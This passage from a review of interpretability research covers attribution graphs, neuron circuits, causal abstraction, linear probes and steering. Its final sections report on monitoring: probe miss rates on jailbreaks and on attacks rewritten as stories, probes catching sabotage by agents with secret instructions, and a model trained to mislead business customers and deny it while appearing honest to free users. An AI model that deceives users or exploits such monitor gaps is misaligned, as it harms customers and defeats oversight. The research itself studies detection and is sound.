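The review describes an attribution graph as an "execution trace", a record of what happened on one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing its general method for addition. Researchers have to compare many prompts to find a general method, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

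Transcoders can also split a simple structure into many features. Other research found that some models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, but attribution graphs of the same task show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The line-break study had the same problem. Its ten counting features were real, but recognizing them as pieces of a single curve made the explanation much simpler.

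### Why a head reads from one position and not another

Frozen attention hides the most important step in some tasks. Suppose a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The attribution graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head copied it from earlier in the text. It doesn't show why the head attended to that position.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. A head scores an earlier position by multiplying that position's activation, the current activation and a fixed matrix. If both activations are sums of features, the score also splits into a sum over pairs:

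score = Σ (current feature f) × (earlier feature g) × (weight for f and g)

Other terms cover errors and constants. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally" from the calculation of these scores alone, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

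Kamath and colleagues also examined a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph had shown only that the model copied the letter B from the option for 1945. They found that the relevant heads respond to features that mark an answer as correct. They could change the model's choice by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option. But much of how the model had identified 1945 as correct was hidden in error nodes.

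When researchers asked a model whether a banana is yellow, they found one set of attention heads that responds when an object and a property match, and another that responds when the two clash. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

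This method uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the effects of features through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came from. It also doesn't automatically find features that reduced a head's attention to other positions.

### Circuits made of neurons

Error nodes appear because learned features don't fully reproduce the original model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided them by tracing the model's own MLP neurons. Many researchers had assumed that a circuit made of neurons would need too many of them to be useful.

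The first task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough to do this. Fixing all the other neurons at their average activations left the model's preference for the correct form about as strong as before. Fixing only the 200 almost eliminated the preference.

The connections were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the preference. A diagram with that many connections is too large for a person to read, even if every part of it is correct.

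They then repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat-trained version of the model. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. For each group, they multiplied the neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the answer in ways that fit their supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the neurons for the word "state" did not change the top answer.

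Two models and two methods agree, which makes it more likely that the intermediate step is real and not a product of the transcoder. But Arora and colleagues knew the six groups in advance and chose the strength of each edit separately. The other 234 neurons also influenced the output, and the simple diagram doesn't explain what they do.

One result covered more than a single prompt. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of the same kind and changed the activation of one neuron that responds before the name of a state capital. In most of the questions, changing this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

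### Automating the analysis

Researchers still sort features into groups by hand, which limits how many prompts they can study. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) instead had a language model group the features using descriptions of them. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people. Patel and colleagues also used it to label 1,000 graphs of ordinary Wikipedia text, and a second model picked out the ones that seemed worth a closer look.

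This makes it practical to examine many more graphs, and may eventually give a better estimate of how often they are useful than "about a quarter". But a group can have a sensible label even if the original model doesn't use it as the graph suggests, so researchers still have to test that with edits.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses attribution graphs to trace how a model's earlier features build up the information that a linear probe reads. Such a graph could help explain where a readable representation comes from, but not what later layers do with it. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. Each of its circuits explains one feature for one prompt at one denoising step. Both studies freeze the attention patterns, so their graphs don't explain why an attention head reads from one position rather than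 another.

The most detailed language-model traces described here are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Neither the line-break study nor the attribution-graph work shows whether current frontier models break lines or find state capitals the same way.

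## Why is the computation harder to explain than the representation is to read?

Researchers could read the board in Othello-GPT, the taxi's position in the Manhattan network and the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku almost perfectly. They have come close to tracing the computation only for Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break task, and that account still has gaps. This may be because explaining a computation is a harder kind of problem than reading a variable. Or it may be because researchers have divided networks into the wrong parts or haven't yet done enough work, in which case explanations may catch up.

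### Labels for variables but not for algorithms

A researcher fitting a probe for the Othello board can get the true state of all 64 squares by running an ordinary Othello program on each list of moves. They can then measure the probe's errors on new games to see how well it works. No program can output the algorithm that Othello-GPT uses, so a researcher who proposes one has no correct answer to compare it with and has to test it indirectly, for example by checking whether it predicts the effects of edits.

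Researchers also have to think of an algorithm before they can test whether the network uses it. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and that earlier work relied on a few candidates proposed by hand. The right one may be unlike anything a person would try. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2) with a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

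Labels for a variable don't fully show how the network represents it either, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The Othello program gives the true colour of each disc, but not whether the network records it as "black" or as "mine". This gap misled researchers in 2022.

### One variable or every step

A probe supports a claim about one property at one layer, whereas an explanation of the computation has to cover every step, and errors can build up. If an explanation has ten steps, each correct on 95% of inputs, and the errors are independent, all ten steps are correct on only about 60% of inputs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

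The range of inputs matters as well as the number of steps. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a simple case, a network in which information flows straight from input to output and every neuron applies max(0, z). Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within region k its output is

f(x) = A_k x + b_k

where A_k is a fixed matrix and b_k a fixed vector. For any single input, then, the whole computation reduces to one multiplication and one addition, which anyone with the weights can write down exactly. What is hard to explain is why the network has these regions and how they fit together. Freeborn trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to reproduce a curved landscape with a peak and a crater, and it did so by joining many flat pieces. Someone who had only the equation for one piece would know nothing about the crater.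 Attribution graphs have a similar limit, since each one covers a single prompt.

Part of this difference arises because researchers ask more of an explanation than of a probe. It would be fairer to compare a probe for one variable with an explanation of one step, and researchers have explained some single steps well, such as how attention heads rule out digits in Sudoku. The argument that computation is harder to explain than representation is to read is much stronger for complete explanations than for partial ones.

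### Several routes to the same answer

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that language models run different kinds of mechanism in parallel, with compact, general circuits alongside memorised fragments and simple rules of thumb. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses two routes to add 36 and 59. Othello-GPT may also have a second route, since late in the game it often finds the legal moves before its internal representation of the board is complete.

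Redundancy makes a representation easier to read but the computation harder to explain. A probe needs only one copy of the information, and it can use any extra copies too. An explanation has to include every mechanism that matters, and finding one doesn't show how many others there are. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong edit to one feature may overwhelm the contributions of the other features, so that a researcher mistakes one of several mechanisms for the only one.

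This seems to be the clearest reason to expect a lasting difference between the two tasks, though how much it matters depends on the network. In grokking, which Beckmann and Queloz also discuss, a network that has memorised its training examples later switches to a more compact method that works on new ones.

### When any algorithm fits

Different computations can share a representation, as the three rules for XOR did, and interventions are supposed to tell them apart. In one common test, researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "the two names appear in the same order both times". They train a reversible map that converts an activation into a new list of numbers, part of which stands for the variable. They run the network on two inputs, swap that part between the runs, convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish. The score is how often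 the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, this test can't show which algorithm a network uses. Under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task can get a perfect score on any network that solves the task. The two main conditions are that the activations at each layer still distinguish every input, and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.

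These conditions are enough because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. If an activation identifies the input, the map can calculate the proposed variable from it, whether or not the network does. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the network contributes little more than a way to generate that output.

Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice. They used sentences where the next word is the name of the person receiving something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, that word should be "Juana". With a flexible map, they got perfect scores even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only on a fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

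Flexible maps can also make it harder to tell where a network represents a variable. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike in the same way, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The 2026 paper *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes more generally that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

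One remedy is to test the map on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did poorly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases a reply on this kind of failure, accepting that a network may, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map can match to it, but arguing that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using a general idea of sameness, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that follows how the network works may extend to new inputs in this way, but an artificial one is very unlikely to.

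The same paper reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causally used variable non-linearly. That is a practical reason to prefer linear maps, but researchers may have missed such variables because they mostly look for linear ones.

The same dilemma came up earlier in debates about probes, because a flexible probe could memorise meaningless tags. Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy. The mapping problem therefore affects reading as well as explaining, and moving from probes to interventions didn't remove it.

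### Linear maps can invent a variable too

Restricting the maps to linear ones helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that it isn't enough. One of its examples is addition. By hand, 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one from the last column, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a model has a "carry" variable, replacing its value for the first sum with its value for the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

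Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but researchers could not reliably find a carry variable using maps that only rotate the activations. They found a much better one by adding a linear map on just two of the rotated dimensions. Within these two dimensions, one direction distinguished sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction could change the answer by 10. The linear map had connected the two directions, so swapping the carry information pushed the activation along the direction that could change the answer.

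Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model evidently doesn't depend much on the original two, although later components may have compensated for their removal.

Sutter and colleagues used the same method to find a variable that no sensible model of English would have, which makes verbs singular after "man" and plural after "woman". This resembles the dormant routes that patching can activate, but here the direction that changes the output can be active in normal use. When they looked for the real link between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the original activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms. In the false cases, both groups of activations lay in a region where the output did not change.

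Such checks can expose a false variable only if a researcher runs them. People add by carrying a one, so a high score on the swap test alone could easily have convinced someone that Llama does too.

### Strong signals for simple features

Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to report two unrelated properties of its input, one linear and the other highly non-linear. It reported both correctly on all the new examples. The two properties play the same role in the layer just before the output, since each determines one yes-or-no answer. Yet the linear property accounted for more than 50% of the variation in that layer's activations, and the non-linear one for only about 5%.

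Any method that looks for the strongest patterns will therefore find the simple property first. Comparisons between networks go wrong for the same reason. On a standard measure of similarity, the network that had learned both tasks was close to networks that had learned only the easy task and far from those that had learned only the hard one.

The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and training on the hard task first narrowed it. A complex function can also have several intermediate forms. For example, more than one set of boundaries can compute XOR, and a network that mixes them spreads the signal over more dimensions.

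Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easy to detect and miss others that matter as much. Editing a feature can confirm its role but can't reveal features nobody looked for. These missed features could explain why accounts built from readable features so often leave part of the behaviour unexplained. A linear probe could still read the complex property if someone had the right labels, because the network's last step reads it with a weighted sum.

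An extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version shows the idea. To add 3 and 4 secretly, we can disguise each by adding a random number and keeping only the last digit:

3 + 8 → 1

4 + 9 → 3

Someone who doesn't know the secret numbers can still add the disguised numbers to get 4. We then subtract 8 + 9 = 17, which gives −13, and add 20 to return to a single digit, 7. Real schemes can carry out any sequence of additions and multiplications this way, keeping every intermediate result encrypted.

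So a system can compute systematically with information that no simple probe could read. In this example, though, the hard part is reading the representation. Anyone can see that the machine adds 1 and 3, but not that those digits stand for 3 and 4. The example shows that understanding the computation doesn't guarantee understanding the representation, but it doesn't show that the computation is always the harder of the two. Lampinen and colleagues add that encrypted computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

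### How reading helps to explain

A linear representation is also a tool for finding circuits. Like the logits, the amount of any property that lies along a direction w in an activation x is a sum with one term per component:

w·x = w·embedding + (w·output of each head) + (w·output of each MLP)

A researcher needs the right direction to compute these terms, and can then rank them to see which components wrote the property. In Othello-GPT, this kind of calculation led from a probe's reading of the disc on C4 to neuron 421 in the second layer.

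The method works backward one step at a time. To explain why a neuron was active, researchers have to repeat the calculation on its inputs, whose effects no longer simply add up because the neuron's function is non-linear. Even so, a good probe often provides the starting point for an explanation, so being able to read a representation should make at least some computations easier to trace.

### When reading is the hard part

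Reading a representation looks easy mostly when someone already knew what to look for. Freeborn argues that the representations deep networks learn often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and that a network's competence is often spread over fragments that each work in a limited range. If so, a probe for the textbook variables may score poorly even on a network that does the task well. The line-break researchers also made no progress until they used features found without labels to work out what to measure.

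A fair comparison would also supply the right algorithm in advance. Testing it may then be manageable, though the false carry variable shows that this needs care. Unknown variables and unknown algorithms are both hard to discover, but an algorithm is harder because it consists of several variables and the operations that connect them.

### Consistent circuits or specific ones

If computation is hard to explain because networks are being divided into the wrong parts, better parts should give better explanations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of different parts in five language models with roughly two to four billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions.

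For each of 1,000 examples per task, an automatic method scored how much every part of the model contributed to the answer, and the top 10% formed that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. If the task's circuit describes how the model does the task, it should make up most of each example's circuit, and ablating it should harm that task more than ablating another task's circuit. The table gives results for two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

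| Parts and scoring method | Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit is the task's own |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and whole MLPs are consistent but not very specific to any task. Building circuits from neurons makes them task-specific, but few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features, the best-known alternative to neurons, and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

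The circuit also depends heavily on the scoring method. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits), the overlap between the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task was 0.23, while the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks was 0.56. Switching methods therefore changed the circuit more than switching tasks did.

An automatic ranking selected these circuits, and nobody worked out what their parts do, so the results aren't direct evidence against hand-traced accounts such as the one for line breaks. The circuits also include a fixed 10% of neurons, which is tens of thousands for each example, and many of these may be noise. But neurons remained much less consistent than larger components at every circuit size Li and Subramani tried.

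The overlap between tasks may also be real. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, which plausibly do general work that every task needs. If so, expecting each task to have a separate circuit is a mistake. Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani compared it with other tasks and ablated only the parts belonging to addition's own circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the others.

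### Would more labour close the gap?

Language models can already do some circuit tracing, such as labelling groups of features. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research programme. Explaining a computation can take a lot of work because the explanation has many steps, must hold for many inputs and may involve several routes. Automation should help most with this difficulty. Automated systems could also suggest algorithms that no person would think of.

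Automation is less clearly useful when several explanations fit equally well. The search that found 85 working subnetworks in a tiny XOR network was already fully automatic. More searching produces more candidates, so researchers also need tests that can reject them.

### What should interpretability aim for?

Researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation is the right goal. Sharkey and colleagues argued in January 2025 that reverse engineering is necessary, because networks may use concepts that people don't have and so wouldn't think to look for. Networks can use unexpected cues even in familiar tasks. For example, some image models recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the belief behind this programme that trained networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand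 and can find through careful experiments. It suggests that a theory of how networks learn could better justify the programme's assumptions and explain why particular mechanisms form.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, treats explanations as useful models for predicting and controlling a network. It describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm and points to growing doubts that such a search can succeed.

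Joshi and colleagues see value in this position because a circuit that supports reliable interventions is useful even if nobody can prove that it is the model's true computation. But they warn that researchers can use the position as an excuse for vagueness, claiming success on easy substitutes and avoiding the question of whether their results generalise.

The two sides are closer than these descriptions suggest. Sharkey and colleagues themselves define understanding by what it allows people to do, such as predicting a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* ties good explanations to the goals of the people who use them, but it also points out that those people almost always want to know about cases they haven't yet observed.

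Researchers still disagree about whether partial explanations can make such predictions reliably. The line-break study is some evidence that they can, because its incomplete explanation was enough to predict that adding "@@" to a text would make the model miscount.

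## What can be done with a readable representation whose use is unexplained?

Few readable representations are as well understood as the character count in the line-break study, but the others can still be useful. How much someone needs to know about a representation depends on what they want to do with it.

| Purpose | Example in Othello-GPT | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a state | Was the last move illegal? | A pattern that goes with the state, including on the inputs where people will use the detector |
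| Change behaviour | Make the network treat F5 as empty | A direction that later layers respond to, with few side effects |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | In which positions will the network play an illegal move? | How the representation affects the output, and what can override it |
| Explain a decision | Why did the network play this illegal move? | The steps that led to this output |

Detection is the least demanding use of such a representation. A detector computes a score from the activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can work even if no later layer uses the information, as long as the score stays correlated with the state being detected.

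### Detecting illegal moves in Othello-GPT

A board probe reads what is on each square at one moment, so it doesn't directly show whether the latest move followed the rules. Cao and colleagues therefore built detectors for the moves themselves. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and read the activation at that move after the sixth of the network's eight layers.

Their linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and its AUC was 0.94. A second probe, which also identified the broken rule, was 78% accurate. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although the network's first layer computes which squares are occupied.

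Another detector used no examples of illegal moves. It measured how far the activation z travels from one move to the next:

d = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖

After an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than normal for that stage of the game. The detector compares the steps just before a move with those from that move onwards, so it also needs the next three moves. Its AUC was 0.68 when Cao and colleagues measured the steps between the original activations, and 0.75 when they measured them between sparse autoencoder features. With the best threshold for the original activations, it flagged about 66% of the illegal moves and 37% of the legal moves used for comparison.

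Cao and colleagues did not test a board probe as a detector. Their linear probe classified 99.4% of squares correctly, so combining it with an ordinary program that applies the rules might well work better than either of their methods.

They also tested the detectors only on illegal moves that they had inserted. When they let the network play 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, 115 contained an illegal move. The study doesn't establish whether the detectors would catch the network's own illegal moves, why the network plays them, or why an illegal move makes the steps shorter.

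### Detectors in language models

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million requests, it would catch 90 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. They therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when setting their thresholds.

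The table compares a linear probe and the probe chosen for further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the request. The probes were not trained on long prompts, jailbreaks or attacks rewritten as stories.

| Test | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
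| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. The long prompts were mostly code, often more than 900,000 tokens of it, so a short harmful request hardly changed the average. The chosen probe scores overlapping windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score, but a longer prompt is more likely to produce a high score by accident. A related design that picks out the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

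Kramár and colleagues fixed most of the long-prompt problem without learning anything about how Gemini uses the information. Google drew on their findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. But the chosen probe still missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories, which no one would have expected from its results on short prompts alone.

### How reliable is steering?

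A good probe doesn't guarantee a direction that changes behaviour, as the truth-probe experiment showed.

A common steering method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of answers to the same question, where one answer shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this method on Llama-2-7B with a set of multiple-choice questions for each of 36 behaviours. Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported that, for several behaviours, steering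 had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs.

Steering worked best when the differences between the paired answers pointed in similar directions. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent a behaviour along one coherent direction. Their evidence is a correlation, so a set of questions that mixes several behaviours could produce the same pattern. They also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that steered about equally well, even though some pairs were almost perpendicular. So successful steering doesn't show that a researcher has found the one direction the model uses for a behaviour.

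Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the side effects of steering in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours, Raj looked for the strongest push in each direction that kept the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a limit, then checked the result on new questions. On average, steering raised the probability of the desired answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Because these are averages over many questions, steering could still often go wrong on individual ones.

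The limits on side effects held up less well:

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases where Raj found a usable push | Cases that also passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Some of the failures at the strictest limit may be due to cautious statistics rather than real damage. But steering also harmed abilities that Raj had not protected. With the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, although that test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

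Steering also carried over from multiple-choice questions to free writing for some behaviours but not others. Steering against flattery reduced it, and steering towards it increased it. For made-up facts, steering in either direction raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale. A direction that controls which answer a model picks from a list may therefore not control the same behaviour when the model writes freely.

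Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for getting two Gemma models to bring a given concept into their answers. No method that edits activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. When the instructions were in languages other than English, most methods still brought in the concept about as well, but the answers usually followed the instructions less closely.

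One advantage activation steering still has over a prompt is that its strength can be adjusted. Users have to measure its side effects on their own tasks, because successful steering reveals little about what else the direction affects.

### A good detector for an unexplained error

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could recognise cases as hazardous or benign. A linear probe on the model's activations separated the two kinds with an AUC of 98.2%, but the model itself recognised only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases.

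The paper describes this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output. That figure appears to be the probe's AUC of 98.2% minus the 45% of hazards that the model recognised. These aren't comparable, because an AUC measures how well scores rank the cases, while the 45% depends on one particular cut-off. Still, a probe that ranks cases this well could flag many of the hazards that the model misses.

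The probe can't explain why the model calls a hazardous case benign. There are at least three possibilities, and each leads to a different prediction about new cases:

- **Later layers don't use the information.** The model's answers will then depend on other clues, and a new case could be missed however strongly the probe responds to it.
- **The information reaches the output, but the model leans towards "benign".** It should then miss mainly the borderline hazards, and shifting its final scores should correct many of its errors.
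- **Another signal overrides it.** The model should then miss hazards wherever that signal is present, for example in cases with reassuring wording.

The researchers also tried to correct the errors by steering the model. The more successful of the two reported methods fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had recognised. This raised the number of recognised hazards from 65 to 80 of 144. These counts exclude any new false alarms on benign cases. The other method steered sparse autoencoder features and changed no answers, although the researchers had found 3,695 features associated with hazards.

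These results don't settle which explanation is right. The 19 corrections don't show what the model normally relies on, and the features could have failed because they were the wrong ones or because the push was too weak. To find the cause, researchers would have to trace what happens between the layer where the probe works and the answer.

### Is detection enough?

For many purposes, the errors don't need to be explained. Someone who runs a filter can measure its misses and false alarms on a sample of their own traffic, then decide whether it is good enough. Probes also need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. When they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combination made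 fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Probes can also compete with language-model monitors on harder tasks. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement contradicted by something earlier in the conversation or by a well-known fact. They used the probes to look for sabotage by AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task. Their best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. They recommend such probes for any deployment of a risky model but warn that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

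The main objection is that a detector can fail unnoticed. It relies on a correlation, which can break if the inputs change or the network starts to compute its answers differently. The detector will still produce scores, and they may look normal. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on an incomplete understanding of a model.

There is good evidence that changes in the inputs can make a probe perform worse. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on data like their training set, and 0.20 to 0.28 lower on a different collection of conversations. Such a large drop isn't inevitable, since an earlier probe on a much larger model scored about 0.96 on the same collection.

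The effect of changing the network is less clear. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models, then applied them unchanged to models made by training those four further. The extra training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17° to 35°. Even so, the probes' AUC never fell by more than 0.015, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC.

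However, on harmless prompts that sound alarming, the probes' false-alarm rate rose from 29–42% on the original models to 38–68% on versions that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores rise together, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts pass the threshold. Similarly, thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful requests in one collection caught only 19–34% in another.

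New labelled examples would expose all of these failures, and collecting them doesn't require knowing how the model works. The objection is stronger when people can't agree on the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, their probe flagged 94% of the denials made to business customers but only 2% of the same denials made to free users.

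They argue that the probe is right in both cases, because the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, someone who questioned the model only as a free user would get a reassuring result about a model that misleads other customers. Alternatively, the probe may miss a false statement. More examples of the same denials can't settle this, because their correct labels depend on which explanation is right. Researchers would need to find out whether the model uses any information about the goal when it answers a free user.
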